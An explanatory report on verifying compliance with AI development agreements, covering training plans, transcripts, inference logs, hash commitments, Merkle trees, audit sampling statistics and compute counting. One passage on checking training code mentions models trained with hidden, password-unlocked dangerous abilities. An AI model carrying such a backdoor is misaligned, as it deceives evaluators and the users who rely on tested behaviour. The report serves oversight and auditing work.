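# Verifiable records for auditing compliance with AI development and deployment agreements

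## What does an auditor of an AI agreement need to see?

An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) sets rules for how a developer trains and uses AI models. The developer may be a company under domestic law or a state under a treaty. An auditor has to find out whether the developer follows the rules. Technical papers usually call the developer the Prover and the auditor the Verifier, terms that come from computer security.

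In September 2026 nearly two dozen technology executives signed an accord with the US president that endorses outside audits, though Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the document carries no legal weight. Six of their companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Comparable agreements between states are still proposals.

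An auditor cannot learn much from the outside of a data centre. Satellite images give a rough idea of its size, and other sources may reveal which chips it holds, but the same chips can run almost any computation, forbidden or allowed. For this reason, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 study of possible treaties by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that watching from a distance is not enough to verify rules on AI models. The developer has to cooperate, and it can do so by providing records, which are digital objects that show how it trained a model and what it did with the model afterwards.

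### Training, weights and inference

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a prediction of what comes next. The prediction depends on a long list of numbers called the model's weights, or parameters. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them.

Developers train a model on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the computer feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large training run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a run by its number of operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Machines fail during such long runs, so the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.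 A checkpoint often includes the state of the optimizer, the part of the code that calculates how far to move each weight.

Once the weights are final, the developer can run the model for users. This is called inference, and it involves taking in a user's tokens and producing new ones without changing the weights. Developers also commonly fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Fine-tuning can take very little computation compared with the original training run, but it produces new weights, so the model in service may not be the one that passed its tests.

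An auditor cannot simply read a model's billions of weights to learn which texts it was trained on or how many operations the training took. That information has to come from records the developer kept during training.

### An example agreement

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. It trains a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in 500,000 steps, which makes 20 million tokens a step. It then serves 200 billion tokens a day to users. The agreement has three rules:

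1. No training run may use more than 2×10^25 operations.
2. The developer must keep a list of hazardous biology texts out of its training data.
3. The developer may serve only registered models that have gone through evaluation (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), and it must keep its logs for a year.

The case is invented, but Harack and colleagues discuss similar rules: limits on the computation used to train a model, bans on data that could help someone build weapons, and a requirement that only models with a clean training history may run.

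### The five records

Before training, only the training plan exists. It contains the data, code and settings, along with the starting weights or, for a new model, a verifiable source of the random numbers that set them. Harack and colleagues treat a complete plan as a recipe that anyone with enough chips should be able to follow to produce the same model, apart from small differences caused by the hardware.

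During training, the developer compiles a full record of the run, called the training transcript. It contains the data in the order the model processed it, the settings, the code and the checkpoints. The transcript is evidence of what the chips did, so an auditor can compare it with the plan to check whether the developer did what it said it would do.

After training, an auditor can run the model on test questions or compare its final weights with those of another copy. At two bytes each, the weights in the example take up 400 gigabytes.

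Two more records, the inference plan and the inference log, cover the model's use. The plan is a declaration of which model will run, on what hardware, for which uses and under which limits. It can be detailed, with separate limits for different groups of users, or short. A plan that gave only the model's fingerprint (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file changes) and the identity of the machines could still support a simple rule about which models may run. The log, which Harack and colleagues call an inference transcript, records what the model received and produced. A minimal version holds the model's fingerprint, the input and output tokens and some data about the exchange. These logs grow quickly. In the example, a year of logs contains 73 trillion tokens, more than seven times the training data.

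An auditor who reviews the training plan can object before training starts. After training, the auditor has much more to examine, but a forbidden model may already exist.

*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), short for Forensic AI Life Cycle, gives criminal investigators a much longer list than these five records. It divides the life of an AI system into seven stages (governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, model integration, deployment and use) and catalogues the artefacts that each may leave behind. Much of the catalogue overlaps with the five records, including checkpoints, training parameters, prompts, outputs and log files. It also includes payments for datasets, contracts for rented servers, old versions of the software, and billing logs.

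The two lists differ because forensic investigators arrive after the event and have to gather whatever traces remain. For that reason, Staeves and colleagues put their stages in no fixed order and advise investigators to search all of them. An agreement, by contrast, can require the developer to make particular records in advance, in a form that suits the auditor. Staeves and colleagues also found that investigators have fewer reliable methods for the model itself than for any other artefact, and they recommend starting with ordinary documents. When they tried their scheme on the US investigation of a 2018 crash in which an Uber automated car struck a pedestrian, most of the 30 artefacts were policies and procedures. An auditor of an AI agreement could use ordinary documents as a cross-check, since a large bill for rented chips would cast doubt on a claim that no training took place. FALC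 leaves out the end of a system's life, including the traces of deletion. That gap would matter under rule 3, because someone has to be able to tell whether a missing log ever existed.

| Rule in the example agreement | Records that could test it | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 2×10^25 operations in a training run | Training plan; training transcript; weights | The size of the model, the amount of data and the number of steps, first as planned and then as carried out |
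| 2. No listed biology texts in training | Training plan; training transcript; weights | Listed texts among the declared data or the data the model took in; knowledge in the finished model that points to them |
| 3. Only registered, evaluated models in service, with logs for a year | Weights; inference plan; inference logs | A match between the registered model, the declared model and the one that answered users; an unbroken year of logs |

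Some records in a row are stronger evidence than others. Under rule 2, the weights are only weak evidence of whether a model was trained on the banned texts. An auditor can test whether the model knows things it is unlikely to have learned without them, but Harack and colleagues point out that widely known science may be enough for a model to reach dangerous conclusions. A worrying answer would not show where the knowledge came from, but it would be a reason to go back to the data.

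### Genuine, complete, compliant

If the developer hands over all of these records, the auditor still has to check whether they are genuine, whether anything is missing, and whether what they show complies with the rules. These questions are easy to confuse, and an audit that confuses them can reach the wrong verdict even when the evidence is good.

A record has integrity if training or use produced it and nobody has altered it since. A transcript of a run that never took place lacks integrity, even if nobody has altered the file since it was made up.

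Completeness means that the developer has left out no record, and no part of a record, that the agreement covers. An auditor cannot confirm this by examining one document more closely, because the missing item may be elsewhere. At peak speed, the example developer's chips could reach the limit in rule 1 in about 23 days, so the developer could do many runs in a year besides the one in the transcript. Harack and colleagues point out that, in general, a developer can easily show that something exists but has great difficulty showing that something does not.

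Nuclear inspectors faced the same asymmetry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) historically began by checking that a state's first report of its nuclear material was correct. In 1991 it uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should verify completeness as well as correctness, according to a chronology from the U.S. Department of Energy (2021). The IAEA says that nobody can deal effectively with the completeness problem without a high level of cooperation from the state.

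An auditor also needs to check compliance, because records can be authentic and add up and still show a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer as "honest but non-compliant" if it truthfully declares training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. Under rule 2, for example, a developer might submit a complete, unaltered list of every file it trained on, with forty files that are on the banned list. An auditor who confirmed only that the records were authentic and added up would pass this developer, as the developer may have expected.

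### Declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues base an audit plan on these distinctions. The developer first confidentially declares which large computing clusters it owns and what it used them for. The auditor then has two broad tasks, each with two parts. The first task is to verify that the declared work follows the rules, and the second is to verify that there is no undeclared work.

- **1.A** The declared work is accurate: the developer really did the training or inference that it described.
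- **1.B** The declared work has the properties that the rules require.
- **2.A** The developer made no undeclared large-scale use of the clusters it declared.
- **2.B** The developer has no undeclared large-scale clusters that it could use for violations.

Subgoal 1.A corresponds to integrity and 1.B to compliance. Completeness covers both 2.A, which concerns work missing from the records of a known data centre, and 2.B, which concerns work done in an unknown one. The main approach to 2.A is compute accounting, which compares the computing capacity a developer had with the capacity its declared work would have used. Even perfect logs from declared clusters cannot establish 2.B.

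If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can have occurred. But a developer that wants to cheat needs to make only one of them false without being caught, and a rational one would choose the claim where detection is least likely. Say an auditor would catch a false transcript nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only one time in ten. The chance of catching a determined cheat is then roughly one in ten, and more work on transcripts will not improve it. Baker and colleagues caution that small violations under different subgoals can add up to a large one. They suggest allowing a margin, for example by checking each subgoal against half of the overall threshold.

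Their scheme covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The example developer works at that scale, but some violations of its agreement would take far less computation. Rule 1 concerns an enormous amount of computation, which would be hard to hide in the records. But a collection of 20 million tokens banned under Rule 2 would fill only one of 500,000 training steps. Baker and colleagues say that their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a violation could then take very little computation. Rule 2, as an absolute ban on certain texts, is therefore probably the hardest of the three rules to verify in full.

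Later research has adopted this division of labour. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) addresses how to capture raw evidence from a data centre. It leaves to separate, later steps the work of checking whether declared computations match the evidence and whether those computations were allowed.

### How strong the evidence has to be

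The same record can satisfy one auditor but not another. Harack and colleagues imagine a foolproof verification system that covers 80% of a developer's hardware, and ask how worrying the other 20% would be. They think the answer depends on why the parties wanted the agreement. For the example developer, the uncovered 20% would be 2,000 chips, which at peak speed could reach the limit in rule 1 in just under four months. A regulator on good terms with a company might accept that, but a rival government probably would not.

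*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) turns this range of attitudes into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. At level 1, the auditor spends a few weeks testing a system and largely accepts the company's statements about training, so the audit would not detect intentional concealment. A level 2 audit lasts months and relies mainly on direct evidence, including samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its computing power. It can expose negligence and selective reporting but would miss an undisclosed training run. Level 3 adds full access, years of continuous monitoring and compute accounting. This is enough to uncover most concealment, but a very sceptical party still would not rely on it where the stakes were very high.

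At level 4, auditors assume that a rich and motivated developer will cheat whenever it can. This level requires logs that reveal tampering, hardware tests, unannounced inspections, and several independent audit teams. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" and have agreements between the United States and China in mind. With very high uncertainty, they estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

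Auditors may need the high levels for companies as well as states, since a company may also have a great deal to hide. Brundage and colleagues think that domestic regulators could come to need level 4 if AI grows dangerous enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, design for a well-resourced state that tries to evade the rules, and note that many of the same methods would work for domestic rules on companies. They add that where a technical check is not ready, more physical access can often take its place, for example by letting inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras.

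A regulator that trusts a company may accept a sample of the logs under rule 3 chosen by the company's own staff. A rival state would want to choose the sample itself, from logs that the developer could no longer change, and would want some assurance that the machines had served nothing beyond what the logs record. The state under audit fears that an inspection will hand its weights or its users' prompts to an adversary. It may never agree to show the records unless the auditor can examine them in confidence.

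## How can a record be fixed when it is made and checked later?

An auditor may not see a record until months after the developer made it, and may never see all of it. To rule out changes in the meantime, the two parties can use a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the file is a one-line prompt or the 400 gigabytes of weights in the example. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

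### Commitments, signatures and dates

A developer can fix a record by sending the auditor a hash of its training transcript on the day the run ends. The auditor cannot read the transcript from the hash, but if the developer later hands over an edited version, the hashes will not match. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Harack and colleagues suggest that parties who want more certainty could use several hash functions in parallel, so a cheating developer would have to defeat all of them.

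A plain hash does not hide a short or predictable record. If the developer committed to its number of training steps with a plain hash, the auditor could hash every whole number up to ten million on a laptop and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a random number, called a salt, to the record, hashing the two together, and keeping the salt secret until it reveals the record. The auditor would then have to guess the salt as well, which is infeasible if the salt is 32 bytes long.

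A hash does not show who produced it, so the developer adds a digital signature. The developer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. It computes the signature from the hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. Individual machines can also hold keys and sign their own records. However, a thief who copies a private key can forge signatures, and a developer can sign a false record.

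Signatures may also have to stay convincing for many years. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not said which algorithms are affected, but the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards are not. The US National Security Agency called such discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. A new agreement would do well to require the newer standards from the start. An auditor who already holds a record's hash could still use it to check the record even if its signature could be forged, because comparing two hashes does not require a signature.

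The date needs separate evidence, since a signer can set its own clock to any time. If the developer sends its commitment straight to the auditor, the auditor can note when it arrived. Otherwise, a third party can receive the hash, add the time and sign both. This trusted timestamp proves that the record existed by that time, though the record may be older.

### One hash for a billion log entries

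The developer could commit to a whole day's inference log with one hash, but then the auditor would need the whole log to check a single entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and carries on until one hash, the root, is left. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

```
                root
             /        \
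         1-4            5-8
        /   \          /   \
     1-2     3-4    5-6     7-8
     / \     / \    / \     / \
    1   2   3   4  5   6   7   8
```

The developer gives the auditor only the root. Later, to prove that entry 3 was in the log, it hands over the entry and three hashes: those of entry 4, of the pair 1-2, and of the group 5-8. The auditor then rebuilds the path to the top:

1. Hash entry 3.
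2. Join the result to the hash of entry 4 and hash the two together, which gives 3-4.
3. Join that to 1-2 and hash again, which gives 1-4.
4. Join that to 5-8, hash once more, and compare the result with the root.

If entry 3 had changed, every hash on its path would have changed too, and the last comparison would fail. The proof includes the hash of the neighbouring entry, so each entry needs its own salt. Otherwise, if the neighbouring entry held a short prompt, the auditor could guess the prompt and check each guess against the hash.

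Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Eight entries need three hashes because 8 is 2^3, and a billion need 30 because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. Thirty 32-byte hashes take up 960 bytes, not counting the entry itself. If an average exchange in the example runs to 1,000 tokens, the developer logs 200 million entries a day and reaches a billion in five days. A year's 73 billion entries would need 37 hashes.

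*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) uses Merkle trees for public logs of web certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. Before hashing, the computer puts one byte in front of an entry and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

Their logs are also append-only, meaning the operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. When the log in the diagram grows from four entries to eight, the operator supplies the hash of 5-8. Anyone who kept the old root, 1-4, can combine it with that hash and check whether the result matches the new root. A consistency proof of this kind needs at most 31 hashes for a log of a billion entries.

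When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. If the operator cannot later prove that the certificate is in the log, the receipt holder has evidence of misconduct. An AI service could issue similar receipts for its users' requests.

An operator can still keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. Laurie and colleagues say that each log therefore has to count as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy to other work. Teams auditing the same developer should at least compare the roots they have received.

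### Commit, challenge, reveal, check

An auditor who already holds the roots can check the records later. Under rule 3, the developer might send one root every night. A month later, the auditor picks 300 entries at random, the developer reveals them with their salts and hash paths, and the auditor checks each one. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper about agreements between rival states, also has the developer commit to its records before the auditor chooses which to check. The developer fails the challenge outright if it cannot produce a requested record or produces one that does not match its commitment.

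The auditor must pick the sample after the developer commits to the record. If the developer knew in advance which 300 entries would be checked, it could make those perfect and invent or alter the rest. Once it has committed, any false entry might be sampled. The developer, in turn, worries that the auditor will pick entries for their commercial interest. To address this, each side can commit to a secret random number, then both can reveal their numbers and use the sum to pick the sample.

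Delay can even help the auditor. Cankaya notes that an auditor can recheck old records with better software, so anyone who cheats has to guess what future tools will find. This works only while the developer still has the records, which is one reason rule 3 requires logs to be kept for a year.

Harack and colleagues distinguish four steps: the developer acts, it commits to a record of what it did, the auditor checks the record, and someone enforces the rules if necessary. The record's integrity is most at risk between action and commitment, because the developer can still rewrite the record freely. If the developer commits to a root every night, it can no longer rewrite Monday's log after discovering a violation on Friday.

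Between commitment and check, the record is safe but a violation can continue. With checks every 90 days, the example developer could complete three 23-day runs between checks, each up to the limit in rule 1. Harack and colleagues expect auditors to want short delays. Developers may prefer longer ones, since delaying access to the data eases their security concerns. The parties may also have to wait for a specialised facility to examine the records confidentially.

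### How many entries to check

Let p be the share of false entries in a log. If the auditor picks one entry at random, the chance that it is genuine is 1 − p. If the auditor picks n entries, the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − p)^n. In every other case the sample contains at least one false entry, so the chance of catching the developer is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of a log's entries are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false entry. If 0.1% are false, 300 checks give only a 26% chance, and the auditor needs 3,000 to reach 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of entries that are false. This number hardly depends on the size of the log, so 300 checks work about as well on a year's log of 73 billion entries as on a log of 10,000.

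Repeated audits increase the chance of catching falsification. If the developer keeps falsifying 0.1% of its entries and the auditor checks 300 a month, the auditor has a 97% chance of catching at least one false entry within a year.

In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues worked out the same statistics for customers who suspect that a storage company has secretly deleted their files. In their example, checking 460 blocks of a 10,000-block file detects the loss of 1% of the blocks with more than 99% probability. They also show that the formula slightly understates the chance of detection, because a real auditor does not pick the same block twice.

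Sampling works badly against very small violations. If the banned biology texts filled only one of the example's 500,000 training steps, the auditor would have to check 475,000 steps for a 95% chance of finding it. Ateniese and colleagues solve this problem for lost data by adding redundant blocks, which let the owner repair small losses. An attacker then has to destroy so much of the file that a sample would probably detect the damage. In their tests, the chance of a successful attack fell from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion. Redundant blocks could protect the logs under rule 3, but they would not help with rule 2, where the violation is the presence of a few texts and there is nothing to repair.

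The formula assumes that the auditor picks entries at random from the whole log. If staff can predict that the auditor checks only weekday traffic, they can put every false entry on a Sunday, and P drops to zero. Picking whole days at random and checking every entry in them is also much weaker than picking the same number of entries from the whole log, because 300 entries from one day give the auditor no evidence about the other 364 days.

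The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false entry. If the auditor recognises false entries only half the time and 1% of entries are false, 300 checks give a 78% chance of finding at least one, instead of 95%. Getting back to 95% takes about 600 checks. The auditor will miss any kind of falsehood that the check cannot detect, however many entries they examine.

Checks can also flag honest entries. If one honest entry in a thousand fails because of a software bug or a damaged disk, an audit of 3,000 entries will produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the auditor treated every fault as cheating, but that a developer would have little to fear if it could explain away every anomaly. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure the usual faults beforehand and agree on steps for investigating them.

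### Bills of materials for AI models

Software companies sometimes publish a bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials extends the list to a model's training data, settings and software. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, objected that readers of such documents must still trust the developer, since nobody can tell from the weights whether the list is right. Their prototype, AICert, used a security chip found in most servers to tie a model's weights to the data and code used to produce them. It worked only for fine-tuning on publicly available data, and no third party had audited it.

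*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that relies on a neutral platform instead of a special chip. The developer uploads its data, starting model and settings, and the platform trains the model. As part of the job, the platform hashes the inputs and outputs, then signs the hashes and the finished bill of materials. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check a file against the signed hashes.

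The extra work took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds per job, however long the training lasted. That was 3% of a 13-second job and less than 0.2% of a 231-second one. Vandendriessche and colleagues ran these tests on a single consumer graphics card, and larger files take longer to hash. The added time should still be small, since hashing the example's 400 gigabytes of weights at a gigabyte per second would take less than seven minutes.

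The restrictions are a bigger obstacle than the cost. To prevent tampering, the platform does not let developers run their own code and supports only a few approved kinds of training. A leading AI company could hardly work that way, and a state would not train its best model on a rival's platform. The design seems better suited to domestic rules for smaller developers, and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it.

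The toolkit in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) gives developers much more freedom. They wrap their own training code in it, and it records hashes of the data and the finished weights, along with a list of the software. But it stores this evidence on the developer's own machine, so unless the hashes go to an outsider immediately, a developer could delete the record of a problematic run and keep a more favourable one.

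### What a commitment cannot prove

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since a certain date, but not that the record was true or complete on that date. A developer can hash an invented transcript as easily as a real one, and AIBoMGen will sign a record of poisoned training data as long as the files are in a valid format.

Early commitments make lying harder, because the developer has to invent a false record before it knows what the auditor will ask for, and that record must agree with everything else it commits to. But if the developer drops a tenth of its exchanges from the log each night before it builds the Merkle tree, every entry the auditor asks for will still match the root. To find out whether the record was true, the auditor needs evidence from outside it, such as a rerun of part of the training, or hashes of the traffic that left the data centre to compare with the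 log.

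## What can a training plan show before training starts?

A complete training plan covers the data, the code and the settings, which Harack and colleagues call hyperparameters. These include the number of weights, the number of tokens in each step and the starting point, either an existing model's weights or a source of random numbers.

A developer could present the weights from an earlier run as random starting weights and so leave that run's operations out of the count. To prevent this, Harack and colleagues suggest that anyone who declares a new model should also declare a verifiable source of randomness. The developer and the auditor could each contribute a secret number to a seed, as they do when they pick a sample of log entries. A public program then expands the seed into 200 billion starting weights. The auditor runs the same program and compares the hashes.

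A developer may refuse to show the whole plan, since the code and settings of a leading model are valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues think that incomplete plans could still help check compliance with some rules, and that states might accept such plans more readily. The auditor needs little more than the type of model and the numbers of weights and tokens to check rule 1, and needs the data but not the code to check rule 2. Even a hash alone has some value, because it commits the developer to a plan before training starts.

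However, nobody could repeat the training from a partial plan, and even a full plan needs details that are easy to forget. The toolkit by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues records the chip model, the operating system, the version of the chip maker's software and the library functions that the training script calls.

### Counting the operations

Rule 1 limits computation because nobody yet knows how to write a workable rule against dangerous AI itself. Scher and Thiergart attribute this to poor understanding of the dangers, and they use large training runs as a proxy for dangerous AI.

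For a standard language model, the auditor can estimate the number of operations, C, from two numbers in the plan:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, so C, the total number of operations, is about 6 × P × D. In the example, P is 2×10^11 and D is 10^13, so C is about 1.2×10^25, or 60% of the cap.

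The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies the same formula for measuring a model against the thresholds in the EU's AI Act. D counts repeated data each time it is used. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Companies may use any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. With that margin, the example run could reach 1.56×10^25 operations, which is still under the cap. If the estimate were above about 1.54×10^25, the auditor couldn't be sure that the run would stay under the cap.

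The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of a chip, and U is the average share of that speed the chips achieve. If the example developer's chips run at 40% of their peak, the planned training takes about 35 days. If the plan reserved all 10,000 chips for 90 days, the formula would give 3.1×10^25 operations, and the auditor should ask how the developer intends to use the 55 days that the planned training doesn't need.

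The first formula works only for dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many large models are sparse and use only some of their weights for each token. If the example model used 20 billion of its 200 billion weights per token, training would take 1.2×10^24 operations, a tenth of the estimate. The plan therefore has to state how many weights are active, and the auditor has to confirm the number in the code. Harack and colleagues also worry that a developer could combine several smaller models into one very large system. They suggest strict declarations of how data and control pass between models.

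Reinforcement learning causes an error in the other direction. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training code makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, and the developer may discard most of the answers. Suppose the example model writes 5 trillion tokens and trains on 1 trillion of them. The formula gives 1.2×10^24 operations for the tokens used in training, but it omits the 2×10^24 operations used to write all 5 trillion.

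The same gap appears when other models generate the training data. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but not the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. It also leaves out the training of the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing model's outputs. If a developer starts from existing weights, however, the earlier training does count. Two runs of the example's size, one continuing from the other, would total 2.4×10^25 operations and exceed the cap.

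Distillation is probably the biggest loophole, since a model could inherit abilities from a much larger one without the larger model's operations counting toward its total. Harack and colleagues think distillation would be very hard to test for, because the code and the amount of computation can look ordinary. Tracing the data would mean tracking the output of every large model, which they consider probably infeasible. They find it more practical to assume that developers will use distillation and to set the limits accordingly. Rule 1 as written doesn't address these issues, so the parties would have to define what counts before an auditor could apply it to anything other than a plain, dense training run.

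### Searching the data

The auditor needs access to the data itself to check rule 2. A developer might instead offer a service for checking whether a given text is in the training set, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that nobody can verify the results without the data.

The simplest test is to compare the declared data with the banned list. Matching hashes will find exact copies, and searching for shared runs of words will also find excerpts, but neither will find a translation or a paraphrase. The auditor also has to search all the declared data, since sampling would probably miss a small collection of banned material.

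*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of language models trained without texts related to biological threats, gives an idea of the work involved in filtering. A program first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then clear the harmless ones. The word list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% in a smaller set for the final phase of training. In the smaller set, the language model cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

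The whole filtering job took 1.5 days on 80 chips, for models trained on 550 billion tokens. At that rate, the same 80 chips would need about 27 days to filter the example's 10 trillion tokens. If the average document is 1,000 tokens long, the word list would flag more than 800 million documents, far too many for people to read.

These percentages show how much the filter flagged, not what share of the hazardous texts it found. The trained models provide indirect evidence of that share. Models of 6.9 billion weights trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when the answer options were not shown side by side, and their knowledge of unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in models that learn from protein sequences.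 Leaving out viral proteins made models of 35 million to 3 billion weights worse at predicting viral proteins but not others. A data rule can therefore change what a model learns even if some banned texts get past the filter.

A developer that wanted to break rule 2 could also disguise the texts. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to look for disguised data, all of which have gaps:

| Check | How it works | What it may miss |
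|---|---|---|
| Frequency analysis | The auditor compares statistics, such as how often each token occurs, with the usual values for that type of data | A few banned texts in ordinary language; honest but unusual data may also raise false alarms |
| Tracing | For a random sample, the developer shows where the data came from: a public dataset, a supplier or a program that generated it | Texts outside the sample; sources that someone has tampered with |
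| Reference model | The auditor measures how well an existing model predicts the data, since poor predictions suggest unfamiliar material | Hazardous texts that resemble normal science |
| Inspection by a model | A capable AI model reads the data and looks for suspicious features | Disguises that the inspecting model cannot see through |

Tracing would be more reliable if the agreement allowed only old public datasets, because anyone cheating would have had to plant material in them years ahead. But the developer could not use recent data, which would probably make its model worse. As another test, Harack and colleagues propose training a well-known algorithm on a random part of the declared data to see whether the data is what it is supposed to be. Baker and colleagues regard all such checks as support for other methods, and they list detecting deliberately deceptive data among the problems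 that still need research.

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a public data trust that would collect text from the internet, set aside hazardous material and license the rest to companies. An auditor would then already know the declared dataset, but would still have to check that the developer had added nothing to it. Chan and colleagues suggest planting secret signatures in the data, so that a model trained on it gives a particular reply to a particular input. A signature could show that the developer used the trust's data, but not that it used nothing else. The scheme is meant for companies within one country, and a state is unlikely to let a rival state choose its training data.

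### Checking the code

Even if the data is acceptable, the code might not train on it. A malicious program could load finished weights hidden in the data files and only appear to train. To rule this out, Baker and colleagues propose that the auditor check whether every update has this form:

W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i))

W(i) stands for the weights at step i. The gradient, g(i), contains one number for each weight, which measures how the error on the current batch of text would change if that weight increased slightly. The update rule, u, turns the gradients so far into a change in the weights. In the simplest case, it multiplies the latest gradient by a small negative number. If a weight is 0.5, its gradient is 2 and the multiplier is −0.001, the new weight is 0.498. The same form covers more complex rules in common use, such as Adam, which also uses earlier gradients.

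For this check, the developer has to split its code into separate functions. The auditor supplies the program that connects them and isolates each one so that it can reach only the inputs it needs. The update rule receives gradients but no data files, so it cannot copy finished weights from those files. Baker and colleagues also suggest limiting the length of the update rule, for example to 10,000 characters, to leave little room for hidden content. The auditor can check the gradients by recomputing them with a different function that is known to be correct.

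The code that computes the predictions and the error is harder to restrict because it needs both the data and the weights. An auditor should examine this code most closely, perhaps with the help of an AI model that reads code. Splitting the code may also slow it down. If it does, the developer could submit its fast version too, and the auditor would check that both versions give nearly the same results.

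Code can pass this test and still produce a model with hidden abilities, such as one that reveals a dangerous skill only after the user enters a password. Someone may have to read the code to find out, but Harack and colleagues note that states could see letting a foreigner read it as a serious security problem. They propose a register that lists only each algorithm's hash and owner. An authority with access to the code, such as the developer's own national regulator, would publish its verdict on each algorithm. If a verdict turned out to be wrong, other states would have reason to distrust that regulator. Harack and colleagues also suggest small trial runs on known data, which could show how well a secret algorithm learns without revealing how it works.

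### Approval before training

An agreement can forbid the developer to start training until its plan has passed review. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a regulator to license any training run above 10^25 operations. The example developer would need such a licence, even though its run stays within rule 1.

A company could ignore a legal requirement of this kind, and so could a state. Harack and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, called greenlighting, in which the training hardware stays locked until the plan passes:

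1. The developer submits its plan in a facility that both sides have checked.
2. The auditor's tests run there, so the plan stays confidential.
3. If the plan passes, the licensing authority signs a licence that is valid only together with that plan.
4. The developer uses the licence to unlock its chips.

Harack and colleagues think future chips could support basic licences, but they call it speculative that hardware could also hold the developer to the licensed plan. The chips would have to reject data or settings that differed from the plan, or at least leave evidence of the difference, without treating ordinary digital errors as cheating. Without such a mechanism, the auditor has to check the training transcript later to see whether the developer followed the plan.

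Greenlighting can cause expensive delays. The arithmetic for rule 1 takes minutes, but searching the data with 80 chips would take about 27 days. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 10,000 chips idle during the search would cost $480,000 a day, or about $13 million in total. Using 800 chips would cut the search to less than three days. The developer can also reduce idle time by submitting its data early, while its own chips are busy with other approved work.

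Central control is a harder problem, because an authority could halt a country's AI development by not issuing licences. Several parties could share the power to sign licences, but Harack and colleagues warn that if every signature is required, every party has a veto, and destroying one of five keys would block all future licences. A rule that any three of five parties may sign would avoid this, but a state might then fear that its rivals would license their own runs and block that state's runs. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement.

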